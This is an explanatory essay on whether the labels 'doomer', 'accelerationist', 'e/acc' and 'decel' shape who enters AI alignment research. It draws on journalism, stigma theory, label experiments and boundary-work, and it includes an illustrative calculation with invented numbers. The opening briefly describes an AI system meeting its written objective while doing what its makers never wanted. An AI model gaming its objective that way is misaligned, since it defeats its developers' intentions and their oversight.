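# How labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist" affect who works on AI alignment

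## What the labels mean and where they came from

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. This is difficult because nobody can write down everything people want in a form a machine can optimise, so a system may meet its objective as written and still do something its makers never wanted. Researchers look for better ways to train systems on human intentions and to check whether a trained system has the goals its developers intended. The field is part of AI safety, which covers every attempt to prevent serious harm from AI, including work on misuse and regulation.

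Capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, overlaps with alignment research. For example, training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers makes it follow instructions more closely, which alignment researchers want, and also makes it a better product. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), employ people to do both kinds of research. So an alignment researcher may well work for a company whose main business is building the systems the researcher worries about.

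For a long time hardly anyone worked on AI safety. *Tech Strikes Back*, a New Atlantis essay on the technology industry's quarrels over AI, traces the field to two overlapping communities: the rationalists, who met online to discuss how to think clearly and avoid bias, and the effective altruists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), co-founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, turned to the risks of AI in 2005. A year later Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started a blog that led to LessWrong, the forum where much of the early discussion took place. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, this niche subculture became the public face of an argument about the whole industry.

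Effective altruism (EA) is a movement to do the most good with given resources, and its donors funded much of the early work on AI safety. Ethan Zuckerman, an internet scholar and critic of the movement, writes in Prospect that some members came to focus on AI because they reasoned that, if future generations count morally, even a small chance of AI destroying them makes prevention a priority. He also mentions the movement's most notorious donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, who defrauded customers of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX.

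AI ethics researchers belong to a separate tradition that studies present harms such as bias, surveillance and loss of privacy, and many of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue that dividing people into two opposed camps is a caricature. People in both camps want stronger regulation of companies, and people within each camp disagree about plenty.

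A cruder way of sorting people has since spread alongside that one. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) observes that online debate about the risk "has begun to turn tribal" and gives "doomer" and "accelerationist" as examples of the name-calling.

### Doomer

The word *doomer* is much older than AI. Merriam-Webster's entry gives two early senses, a judge who passes sentence and someone who foretells bad fates, and illustrates the second with an example from a late sixteenth-century play.

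The modern sense of "doomer" took shape on internet forums about peak oil, the idea that world oil production would soon reach its maximum and then fall, and that industrial civilisation would then collapse. In February 2005 a member of one forum invited others to rate its best-known posters as optimists, moderates or doomers, where a doomer was someone who thought it was all over for the human race.

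Some people called themselves doomers. *Confessions of an Ex-Doomer* (2006), a post on the blog Peak Oil Debunked signed "Doctor Doom", recounts how its writer read a website about the coming crash, sank into "a black despair", became a doomer, and later found holes in the argument. The post describes fatalists, who saw nothing to be done, and "powerdowners", who looked forward to an agrarian life afterwards. Both groups thought the end of modern life was inevitable and called anyone who doubted it an "optimist".

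The word then spread to climate forums and internet humour. By 2018 users of the message board 4chan were drawing the doomer as a cartoon man in his twenties who had given up on everything, one of several caricatures modelled on "boomer". Jem Bendell's paper *Deep Adaptation*, which held that a near-term breakdown of civilisation was unavoidable, gained readers among people who called themselves climate doomers. The climatologist Michael Mann attacked the paper for encouraging inaction.

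Even before people used "doomer" in AI debates, the word suggested someone who had given up. Merriam-Webster's current definition keeps that sense, describing an extreme pessimist who often believes "that efforts to solve problems are futile". This fits alignment researchers poorly, since people who work to make AI systems safe presumably think the effort has some point. The fatalism associated with peak oil is uncommon among people who worry about AI. Even Yudkowsky and others at MIRI, who think extinction is very likely, believe it is worth trying to prevent.

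It is unclear who first applied the word "doomer" to AI. Most of the people it describes did not choose it, and their critics often mean it as an insult. But some people who work on AI safety in Berkeley use it among themselves without malice, as shorthand for a cluster of views.

### Accelerationist, e/acc and decel

"Accelerationist" was also popularised by a critic. The British theorist Benjamin Noys took the word from Roger Zelazny's 1967 novel *Lord of Light* and used it in a 2010 book to criticise French philosophers who had thought the way out of capitalism was to go further into it. The philosopher Nick Land accepted the term, as did some left-wing writers who wanted to use capitalist technology for other ends. Land's group at the University of Warwick had theorised in the 1990s about a runaway capitalism ending in machines that eliminate humanity. Far-right extremists use the word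 for hastening social collapse through violence. In arguments about AI, it usually means only someone who wants the technology developed faster and with fewer restraints, but a hostile reader can invoke the other meanings.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, differs from the other labels here because its members invented it for themselves. A pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced it in May 2022, and The New Atlantis describes the name as a jab at effective altruism. In December 2023 *Forbes* identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Its founders disliked the other side from the start. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of a Twitter conversation, Jezos recalls that they began "ripping on EAs and AI safety" and "bonded over that".

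A doctrine followed in July 2022, and it goes well beyond an opinion about risk. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) start from a contested theory in physics that matter tends to arrange itself to capture and disperse energy. They describe life as matter that does this well, intelligence as a refinement of life, and a market economy as a larger intelligence made up of people and companies. They argue that regulators cannot steer such a system, because it is chaotic and only partly visible and their models of it are crude, so it is better to let it adapt freely and help it go faster. They also profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and expect intelligence to leave biology behind to spread to the stars.

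Many people who call themselves e/acc believe much less than this. *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, Dodds's report for the *Independent*, quotes an investor, Nick Davidov, who sees e/acc as being about solving present problems and leaves aside its cosmic claims. Malcolm Collins, a campaigner for higher birth rates, looked for allies in the movement and found no conferences, meetings or foundations. Some supporters, including the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, joined by adding "e/acc" to their online profiles.

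According to its founders, accelerationism does not oppose alignment research. In a post quoted by The New Atlantis, one of them, bayeslord, complained about people who said it did and called "reliability engineering" valuable work, but also hoped for "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". He objected more to a group of people and their politics than to the technical work, which may not reassure alignment researchers who have friends in that group.

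"Decel", short for decelerationist, is what e/acc supporters call their opponents, who did not choose the name. The founding *Notes* already argued against "proponents of deceleration". E/acc supporters use the word for a timid attitude to the future in general, not just to AI, and The New Atlantis suggests that the typical decel is a Big Tech employee chasing promotions. Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) defined it more narrowly that July, as someone who thinks AI and other new technologies are moving so fast that serious problems are likely, and who wants to slow progress on purpose. The entry's example sentence, from a November 2023 TechCrunch article, describes decels as "still in favor of building new AI tech".

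### November 2023

That article appeared during the event that spread these labels well beyond Twitter. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within days. Dodds reports that eight hours after the dismissal an AI entrepreneur was calling it a "doomer terrorist opening salvo". Andreessen posted "E/Acc!" and Verdon predicted that nobody would trust doomers again. By January the mainstream press was using the two labels to explain the affair. Zuckerman's column in Prospect presented it as an apparent clash between doomers on the board and accelerationists who opposed them. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), the Harvard research centre with which Zuckerman is affiliated, promoted the column as being about a struggle that would define how AI evolves.

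Concern about existential risk may not explain why the board fired Altman. A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that it played little part, and that the directors feared Altman was gathering power and escaping oversight. The source is anonymous and presumably sympathetic to the board, so this account does not settle the question. But several directors had ties to EA, and many onlookers inferred a motive from those ties before anyone outside the board knew its reasons.

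### How much "doomer" covers

Used most broadly to describe what someone believes, "doomer" covers anyone who thinks extinction from AI is plausible enough to act on. That would include the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who signed a public statement on the risk of extinction in May 2023. Others use the word only for people who think extinction is very likely, such as Yudkowsky. Even among people close to the field, some set the threshold at an 80% chance of extinction, while others would count someone who puts the chance at 5%.

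"Doomer" sometimes refers to a political position. In one of Merriam-Webster's example sentences, critics use "AI doomers" for the prominent backers of a California bill to regulate AI. The word can also refer to a faction. The title of Ben Landau Taylor's essay *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* implies that doomers are a group that can have a strategy.

Rob Bensinger, who has worked in communications at MIRI, proposed replacing "doomer" with bands of p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People below 2% would be "AGI risk fractionalists", those from about 2% to 20% "AGI-wary", those from 20% to 80% "AGI-alarmed", and those above 80% "AGI-grim". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or surpasses people at any task.) Bensinger suggested separate terms for views on whether and when to build AGI,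 because a person's estimate of the risk doesn't determine which policy they favor. The bands are only as precise as the estimates behind them, and people who quote a p(doom) do not all have the same catastrophe in mind. The terms have not caught on.

Consider an imagined researcher who has a p(doom) of 10%, works at a frontier lab and opposes a pause in AI development.

| Usage | Does it fit this researcher? |
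|---|---|
| Doomer: thinks extinction plausible enough to act on | Yes |
| Doomer: thinks extinction very likely | No |
| Doomer: thinks extinction inevitable and effort futile | No |
| Doomer: wants AI regulation | Unknown. Someone can oppose a pause and still favour compulsory safety tests |
| Doomer: belongs to the circle around MIRI or EA | Unknown. It depends on friends and employers, past and present |
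| Bensinger's bands | AGI-wary |
| Decel | No, since the researcher does not want a slowdown |
| Accelerationist | Not by definition, though a campaigner for a pause might say so |
| e/acc | Only if the researcher adopts the name |

Nothing about the researcher changes from one row to the next.

### Belief, policy preference and group

The rows differ because a label can refer to a belief, a policy preference or a social group. A belief is an estimate of what AI will do, and new evidence can change it. A policy preference is a view about what governments and companies should do. Group membership depends on whom a person lives, works and argues with, and on who funds the work. All three are correlated, so the shorthand is useful in conversation. Some writers object to it for that reason, saying that it turns a belief into an identity.

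The correlation is far from perfect. The lab leaders who signed the extinction statement kept building more powerful models. According to Bristow and colleagues, many AI ethics researchers want strong regulation but see a negligible chance that AI will escape human control. Some people could even share the doomer's forecast and welcome it. Andrew Critch, who runs an AI safety company, told Dodds that many in e/acc either do not believe in an extinction threat "or think that it's okay".

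This makes the labels' effects hard to measure, because a rejection caused by a label looks the same from outside as one caused by the applicant's views. A lab that rejects an applicant for wanting it to abandon its main project is reacting to a policy preference, and would have done the same if nobody had ever coined "decel". But if a lab rejects an applicant because someone on the hiring panel called them a "bit of a doomer", and nobody asked what they actually think, the label caused the rejection.

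The labels could change who works on alignment in four ways, and each needs its own evidence. Students and engineers might avoid the field, or join it, because of what others would call them. When hiring, employers might treat a label as a sign of poor judgement or disloyalty, or as a recommendation. Donors, companies and governments might steer money towards or away from work because of the labels associated with it. People already inside AI companies might keep a concern to themselves to avoid being called doomers.

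## The view that the labels keep people out

Nobody finds out when a student gives up on alignment research because friends would call them a doomer, since the student never applies. People who think this is common therefore have to argue from what they see and hear around them. The fullest version of the argument comes from Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers Silicon Valley's culture and spends her time interviewing AI researchers and "eavesdropping at SF house parties". She made it in June 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and steers many people towards work on AI risk.

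### Sun's argument

Sun begins with the point that very few people can build frontier AI, which is why labs have offered some of them pay packages of $100 million. Because so much depends on these people, it matters what they admire. Sun thinks Silicon Valley's culture mainly affects what young people decide to do with their lives, including whether they work on safety or capabilities.

Sun thinks the culture increasingly rewards what she calls vice signalling, where founders show off how little they care about the harm they might do. One start-up, Mechanize, advertises that it will automate all human labour. Another, Cluely, has the slogan "Cheat on everything". Next to such founders, a person who wants to build carefully looks timid and is called a "doomer". Sun argues that by treating caution as "doomery", people in the industry keep "very impressionable young people" out of a field they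 would otherwise have joined.

Sun's 2025 essay *are you high-agency or an NPC?*, a half-joking glossary of Silicon Valley slang, calls a "decel" or "doomer" "the lowest-status thing a person can be". Sun suggests that the word stings because a doomer seems to doubt all the beliefs that the valley's factions share despite their many quarrels: that technology drives progress, that brilliant individuals need freedom from bureaucrats, and that markets work better than anything else. In the interview she adds that people in this world imagine doomers blocking the Industrial Revolution and leaving everyone on the farm.

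She adds that the contempt is strongest among start-ups and venture capitalists, who she thinks still make up most of the tech industry. It is weaker at the frontier labs, where many employees are doomers themselves in the loose sense of the word.

Nobody has measured whether the labels keep people out. Sun relies on hour-long, off-the-record conversations with lab researchers and on what she picks up socially. She can learn how a word sounds to insiders this way, but it is a poor way to count the people who stayed away, since anyone she meets at a lab has already joined. She gives no example of a person who turned down safety work because of the word. Her most concrete story about career choices concerns money. A friend doing a PhD at Berkeley told her that about half the cohort were leaving early for jobs at AI labs, and Sun connects such moves to a running joke about the "permanent underclass"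 awaiting anyone without a stake in an AI company. The story supports her wider point that memes can influence careers, but it also suggests that salaries and shares could explain much of where talented people choose to work, whether or not the label "doomer" has any effect.

Sun's worry mostly doesn't extend to alignment research. Technical safety researchers can join a well-developed set of organisations with money and social support. Most capabilities researchers at the labs also want their models to be aligned, and a model that doesn't do what its users intend is hard to sell. Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists behind the field's biggest breakthroughs have also raised the alarm, which gives the work standing among technical people. Sun says an alignment researcher may "get made fun of a little bit by Marc Andreessen" but has the respect of colleagues. Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi,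 likewise concluded that technical safety "seems more insulated" from the low status of doomers.

Sun worries more about policy, journalism and academia. These jobs pay less than lab jobs and come with fewer like-minded colleagues. Lab employees cannot easily do this work instead, because readers and officials would see them as company spokesmen, and Sun thinks they would be right. Other journalists also mock colleagues who take extinction seriously. Senior media people have told her that the Tarbell fellows, who hold fellowships for reporting on AI, are shills for Anthropic or some Silicon Valley billionaire. She says "doomer" has been an extremely effective insult in Washington.

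Sun, the best-known advocate of the view that labels keep people out, thinks they affect alignment research less than any other part of AI safety. A defender of the view could answer that the protection she describes begins only after a person has joined the field. An undergraduate has no alignment colleagues yet, and may have spent years following founders who joke about doomers. Sun does not make this argument herself, but it fits what sociologists have written about stigma.

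### How a word could keep someone away

Erving Goffman, in *Stigma* (1963), described how an attribute can reduce its bearer in other people's minds "from a whole and usual person to a tainted, discounted one". He had in mind people with physical disabilities, criminal records or a history of mental illness, though he also listed radical political behaviour. Link and Phelan, in *Conceptualizing Stigma* (2001), divided stigma into labelling, stereotyping, separation, status loss and discrimination, and argued that it requires all five together, backed by power. Neither work concerns AI, but each of the five parts can be applied to an imagined computer science student who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%.

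The first step is labelling. Most differences between people never get a name, so naming one is a kind of social decision. The name also simplifies, since "doomer" covers both the student's 10% and Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

The label then connects the student to a stereotype of someone gloomy, timid and hostile to technology. Link and Phelan describe a 1987 experiment in which researchers asked people to react to a description of a man or woman, identified as a former mental patient in half the cases and a former back-pain patient in the other half. The belief that mental patients in general are dangerous strongly predicted whether respondents rejected the former mental patient, but had no bearing on how they treated the former back-pain patient. If "doomer" works in the same way, the student's classmates will react to whatever they already think doomers are like, and hardly at all to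 the 10%.

Separation follows when people treat the label as marking a different kind of person, one of "them". The labeled person then loses standing. In studies of small groups, people of lower status get fewer chances to speak and others accept their ideas less readily, even when nobody present could point to a moment of unfairness. Discrimination can be just as hard to notice, since a professor asked to recommend someone for a job might think of another student.

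The most useful part of the theory for explaining who enters a field is that a label can keep people out even if nobody discriminates against them. Link's research on mental illness found that people learn the stereotype early in life, long before they have any reason to apply it to themselves. Someone who later becomes a patient already expects rejection and may avoid people who might reject them. Our student may likewise have laughed at doomer jokes for years and know what friends would say about a job at an AI safety organisation.

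Goffman gives two more reasons why people might want to stay away. He distinguished people whose stigma is already visible from those who can still hide it. A private estimate of 10% is easier to hide than a year at a safety organisation, which stays on a CV permanently. He also observed that stigma spreads to friends and relatives, which is why people avoid or end such ties. A programmer who thinks the risk is negligible but finds the technical problems interesting might therefore avoid alignment research because of who else works on it.

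Link and Phelan treat stigma as a matter of degree that depends on power, which may limit how far their theory applies to well-paid engineers. Their example is a group of psychiatric patients who call certain clinicians "pill pushers", think them cold and arrogant, and avoid them. The patients do everything that stigmatisers do, but the clinicians lose nothing because patients do not control anyone's job or housing. The effect of "doomer" therefore depends on whether the people who use it as an insult also decide who gets hired. In alignment research they mostly do not, since many of the people who hire and fund alignment researchers share the worry. But a founder looking for venture capital can be turned down by an investor who despises doomers. Sun reports roughly this pattern. It suggests that any stigma attached to alignment research is mild compared with the cases the theory was built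 on, and that it most affects people who still depend on outsiders' approval.

### From a belief to an identity

Link and Phelan observe that people *have* cancer or the flu, but in common speech they *are* schizophrenics. "Doomer" also describes what someone is, which is why some people in AI safety dislike the word even when friends use it kindly. Someone can lower their p(doom) from 10% to 3% without much fuss, but a doomer who changes their mind has to stop being a doomer, which sounds more like giving up an identity.

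The objection draws partly on the programmer and investor Paul Graham's view that people cannot argue fruitfully about anything that has become part of their identity, as politics and religion tend to. People pick up many of their beliefs from those around them, so optimists and pessimists about AI already form separate groups. Once the groups have names, people can easily defend their own and dismiss the other.

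If that is right, the label discourages people from entering the field even when it isn't used as an insult. A student who is unsure about the risk might otherwise take an alignment job to find out whether the problems are real and whether they are good at working on them. That is harder if taking the job means joining a side and leaving later looks disloyal. People who are certain of their views risk less by taking the job.

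Nobody seems to have tested this view, and identities also attract people. Some students may join a field because it gives them a group to belong to. Names can also become less hurtful. Many rationalists are happy to be called "rats", which may have begun as an insult.

### Who would stay away

All this suggests that a label would affect some people much more than others. The calculation below uses invented numbers to show how.

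Suppose people choose between safety work and capabilities work, and a person's chance of choosing safety is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the appeal of safety work relative to capabilities work. When the two appeal equally, d is 0 and the chance is 50%. As d rises from there, the chance climbs towards 100%, but more and more slowly. Now suppose the label makes safety work a bit less attractive to everybody, lowering d by 0.5. Take 1,000 people who are committed to safety, 1,000 who are undecided and 1,000 who have little interest in it.

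| Group | d without the label | Chance without the label | Chance with it | Entrants without the label | Entrants with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 3 | 95% | 92% | 953 | 924 |
| Undecided | 0 | 50% | 38% | 500 | 378 |
| Little interest | −3 | 5% | 3% | 47 | 29 |
| All | | | | 1,500 | 1,331 |

The label reduces the appeal of safety work by the same 0.5 for everyone, but it changes few decisions among the committed, who still prefer safety work by a wide margin. The undecided were about equally drawn to two careers, so a small reduction is enough to change many of their decisions. They account for 122 of the 169 people the field loses. Total entry falls by about 11%, and the committed group's share of entrants rises from about 64% to 69%.

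An 11% shortfall would be easy to miss, because applications in a growing field would keep rising and nobody knows how many people would have applied without the label. The change in who enters might be easier to see. The field loses only 3% of its committed entrants, but a quarter of the undecided and more than a third of the few who would have entered despite having little interest. People already in the field might notice that few new colleagues arrive with doubts. Outsiders might notice that alignment researchers increasingly resemble the stereotype, and decide that the label was accurate.

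The result depends on how large the third group is and whom the label hurts most. Most computer scientists probably feel no strong pull towards safety work, so the third group should perhaps be much larger. If it were ten times the size, entry would fall by about 17% and the committed share would rise from 49% to 58%. The label may also hurt some people less than others. Goffman thought that some people are shielded by the beliefs of their own group, and a student who already spends weekends with alignment researchers in Berkeley may not care what venture capitalists think. That would raise the committed share further. But the committed are also the people most likely to be called doomers, and if the word hurt only them, their share of entrants would fall slightly.

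### Whether a label has to change minds

A label could keep people out of alignment work by convincing them that the risk is silly. It could also deter people who still believe in the risk but worry about what others would think of them. Psychologists have tested something close to the first explanation, using "conspiracy theory" as the label.

Michael Wood, in *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (2016), expected the phrase "conspiracy theory" to make claims less believable. In his first experiment, 150 Americans rated how likely various claims were, from 1 to 5. Some claims were speculative, such as that the government secretly carries out terrorist acts on its own soil. Others were true, such as that the government had conducted mind-control experiments on its citizens. About half the participants read that each claim was a "conspiracy theory", and the rest read that it was an "idea". The speculative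 claims averaged 2.46 in both groups. The true claims averaged 3.34 when called conspiracy theories and 3.23 when called ideas, a difference small enough to be chance.

People might already have made up their minds about such things, so Wood invented a scandal. He showed 802 Americans a mock news story in which Canada's governing party denied having paid for its re-election with public money. The headline called the accusations either "Conspiracy Theories" or "Corruption Allegations", and the rest of the story was identical. Readers rated the accusations on a scale from 1 to 7, and the averages were 4.81 and 4.89 respectively. Again, the gap could easily be due to chance, although the experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected even a small effect.

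A later paper, *Is the label ‘conspiracy theory’ a cause or a consequence of disbelief*, replicated Wood's null result with 170 people, then tested whether people instead apply the phrase to claims they already disbelieve. If "doomer" works the same way, an engineer who sneers at doomers had probably dismissed the risk before learning the word.

This is evidence, though not decisive, against the idea that the word "doomer" leads students to drop their fears. Wood tested only the phrase itself, in a headline or a survey question, and contempt may have more effect. In a later survey about the Kennedy assassination, Americans were much less likely to endorse a plot when the question dismissed the belief as "just another conspiracy theory". But that question also called the belief unjustified, so the label may not have caused the difference. The comparison with AI is also loose. Wood suggests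 that films and games have made conspiracies somewhat glamorous, which could offset the insult, while being a doomer doesn't seem glamorous.

Students could keep their beliefs and still stay away from alignment work. Wood points out that the phrase "conspiracy theory" may do more harm to the theorist than to the theory, since popular culture tends to show believers in conspiracies as paranoid and unbalanced. His participants answered anonymously, so they risked nothing by agreeing with a claim. They might have been more careful among people whose opinion they cared about.

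Lantian, Muller and colleagues (2018) studied that social risk directly. They asked some French internet users to write in support of conspiracy theories about the shooting at the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, and others to write against them. Those who wrote in support were more afraid of social exclusion, apparently because they expected others to think badly of them.

Choosing a career is more like writing and signing the text in Lantian and colleagues' study than filling in Wood's questionnaire, because parents and future employers will know about it. A student might hear many doomer jokes, remain just as worried about AI, and still decide to work on something else. But Lantian and colleagues measured what people expected to happen to them, not what they would do about it. Defending a conspiracy theory about a massacre also brings few rewards, whereas an alignment job brings a salary, interesting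 problems and colleagues who admire the work. Plenty of students may expect to be teased and apply anyway.

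## The view that the labels mark the borders of respectable science

Another view is that people use "doomer" to mark off ideas about AI that a serious researcher can safely ignore. On this view, the label belongs with words such as "amateur" and "pseudoscientist", which scientists use for people they do not accept as colleagues. Someone who acquires one of those names is unlikely to get a university post. A doctoral student can ignore a venture capitalist's jokes more easily than the opinion of the professors who will examine the thesis.

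### Gieryn's boundary-work

Philosophers have long looked for a feature that all science has and nothing else does. Karl Popper, for example, proposed that evidence must be able to refute a scientific theory. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, instead studied how scientists draw the line in public, a practice he called boundary-work. One of his examples was the physicist John Tyndall, who lectured in Victorian London and wanted more money and authority for science. When Tyndall compared science with religion, he stressed science's useful, observable facts. Engineers had useful facts too, so when he compared science with engineering, he stressed abstract theory. Both descriptions were accurate, and Gieryn did not accuse Tyndall of bad faith, but each time Tyndall chose the one that favoured scientists over their rivals.

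Gieryn thought scientists do this to expand into territory that others claim (as Tyndall did), to expel rivals from their own field, and to protect their autonomy from governments.

Gieryn's example of expulsion comes from Edinburgh in the early nineteenth century, where George Combe promoted phrenology, the supposed science of reading character from bumps on the head. The city's anatomists argued that only specialists could judge scientific claims. Combe failed to get the university's chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. Some critics of AI safety have made a similar argument. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of the reasons people give for not worrying about AI, records the complaint that many leading safety researchers do not write code and so cannot judge the risk. This complaint is about who is qualified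 to judge, and the risk could be real even if the complaint is fair. The complaint is also harder to make now that much alignment research consists of experiments on trained models.

Alignment researchers have also expanded into a field that other computer scientists had studied for years, often under the name "explainable AI". Their version, mechanistic interpretability, tries to work out how a neural network turns an input into an output. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) draw the usual contrast, in which the older work gave a fairly coarse picture and the newer work aims at a more complete causal story. This contrast may well be fair, but it also flatters the newcomers. Researchers in natural language processing, which deals with human language, have complained that the newcomers ignore mainstream conferences and "reinvent" existing methods, according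 to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online publication Transformer. Some of these researchers have nonetheless adopted the name "mechanistic interpretability". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, and Sarah Wiegreffe explained in 2024 that students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "There is free pizza." A flattering label can evidently draw researchers towards alignment work.

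Gieryn's example of scientists defending their autonomy dates from 1982, when officials in the Reagan administration wanted to restrict scientific publication because they thought the Soviet military was exploiting American research. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences replied that university research had contributed very little to the problem, and blamed equipment sales and espionage. In AI, *AI Risk Skepticism* describes a suggestion that researchers should keep quiet about the risks because public discussion could lead to regulation, threaten funding and cause another "AI winter", a period when AI research falls into disrepute. The motive matches Gieryn's account, but keeping quiet is not boundary-work unless researchers also disown the colleagues who speak up, for instance by calling them doomers.

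Even researchers who did so might have a better reason than money. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic's account of a workshop that the safety nonprofit FAR.AI held that October, traces academics' dislike of speculation to the same AI winters. Earlier researchers had promised far more than they could deliver, and their successors learned to prefer rigorous results to predictions. Someone trained in that tradition would distrust a forecast of extinction even without considering funding.

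Gieryn's theory fits scientists better than it fits many of the people who say "doomer". Andreessen, an investor, has no academic discipline to defend, and neither do government officials. Gieryn's later book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, extends the idea to "courtrooms, boardrooms, and living rooms", where people without scientific training have to decide which experts to believe. An official who dismisses a safety proposal as doomer talk may be making such a decision. But an investor could accept everything alignment researchers say about the technology and still despise them for wanting to slow it down. That investor would be separating people who build things from people who get in the way, with little regard for the quality of anyone's science.

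The timing also counts against this view. Academic researchers kept their distance from alignment well before November 2023, when "doomer" and "accelerationist" spread beyond Twitter, so the word "doomer" probably wasn't what kept them away in those years.

### From fringe subject to popular one

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment and the wider community concerned about existential risk as "very fringe". Saphra compared the academics' wariness to what people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

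These are two people's recollections, but written evidence from the period agrees with them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a long list of research problems, opens by saying that its authors knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. Much of the thinking on the subject was still informal or did not mention existential risk by name. Even *ARCHES* did not try to persuade sceptics that the risk was likely, and was written mainly for researchers already somewhat interested in it.

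Some of the distrust was a response to what the community published. Krueger wrote on LessWrong that certain claims popular there led established academics to place its users on the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little and feel most confident. Transformer's examples of unsubstantiated claims include the idea that AIs might base decisions on what other, imagined AIs would do. An academic who stayed away after reading such posts would presumably have done so whatever the writers were called.

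Academic opinion has since changed a good deal. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments and says that "Academia is not hurting for students." Applications to one well-known training programme rose about twentyfold in three years. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* reports that academics are still a bit more cautious than others about speculating, but that AI can already do so much that little speculation is needed. Few academics will now insist that AI won't manage a particular concrete task soon. Some say that AI will soon surpass people at every cognitive task, but they haven't changed how they live.

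The main obstacle academics describe today is a lack of resources. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no computer science department can afford. Krueger says many researchers feel they have to join a company to study the best models.

Interest in alignment grew quickly in the same years that "doomer" became a common insult. It might have grown faster without the insult. But if the label had kept large numbers of academics away, there should be some evidence of it, and people at universities instead describe many interested students.

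### The borders that safety researchers draw

The AI safety community, like mainstream researchers, decides whose work deserves attention. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) studies the community as an "epistemic culture", roughly the shared habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. It finds that members develop and pass on their ideas in four main settings: online community-building (including forums and career advice), forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. Shazeda Ahmed, who led the work, described these activities at UC Santa Cruz (2025) as reinforcing one another.

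For example, a student might read a forum, talk to a career adviser who reads the same forum, and then enter a prize competition whose judges write for it. The student would learn which questions the community thinks are good ones, without anyone having to turn people away. A student put off by the forum's style would miss all of this.

Critics wrote the paper, which appeared in a special journal issue. The issue's contributors, interviewed in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, argued that a small group of wealthy industrialists limits what computer scientists can say about the AI industry. Transformer is a friendlier source, since its main funder also pays for much of AI safety, but it describes a similar closeness.

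The clearest example is the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. To become a member, a researcher has to earn "significant trust" from existing members, which usually means first posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. The moderators say working on alignment professionally is not enough, so a professor who has published widely on it could fail to qualify.

Hiring can work similarly. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that an unknown applicant is "literally a random person from the internet", whereas taking on an acquaintance is "just so much easier". Hiring acquaintances saves time, which matters to people who expect dangerous AI within a few years. But anyone whom a label has kept away from the parties and forums will be a stranger to the people hiring. Altair's remarks concern only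 one small team, though, and managers in many other professions also prefer to hire people they know.

Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they don't publish at ordinary machine learning conferences. They tended to answer that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. Some may also look down on academic work. A technical researcher interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) suspected "some prejudice" in the safety community and said its members think much of the good research has come from outside traditional academia.

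Navaie (2026) proposes a more formal border in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, arguing that alignment needs stricter standards of evidence than the rest of AI, where a system that works 99.9% of the time counts as excellent. If the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe, researchers have to study the failures and put much less weight on the average. Like Tyndall's lectures, this contrast flatters the speaker's own field. But when Navaie checked ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. The sample was tiny and had only one reader, and by Navaie's own margin of error, as many as 28% of alignment papers could cite such a check. Even so, many alignment researchers would have trouble meeting the standard meant to distinguish their field.

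*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of interviews with 17 experts in the field, found more disagreement among them than an outsider might infer from the community's social life. The interviewer asked everyone to set aside other people's opinions as far as possible, which may have brought out differences that stay hidden in ordinary conversation.

### Who counts as a safety researcher

The most important border may be the definition of the field. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that the habit of treating existential risk as the whole point of AI safety may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and lead people who doubt forecasts of extinction to resist safety measures in general.

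To show how much such researchers contribute, they screened almost 2,800 papers from searches that ended in November 2023, and reviewed the 383 that met their criteria. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a system fail in ordinary use. Others covered attacks on AI systems, methods for monitoring them, and safe ways for a robot or program to learn by trial and error. Only some discussed existential risk, so plenty of people do relevant work without mentioning extinction. But one of the search terms was "robust", which was bound to turn up many papers on noisy data, and the review left out forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. They also didn't ask anyone about feeling shut out, so although the definition may plausibly keep people away, the review doesn't show that it does.

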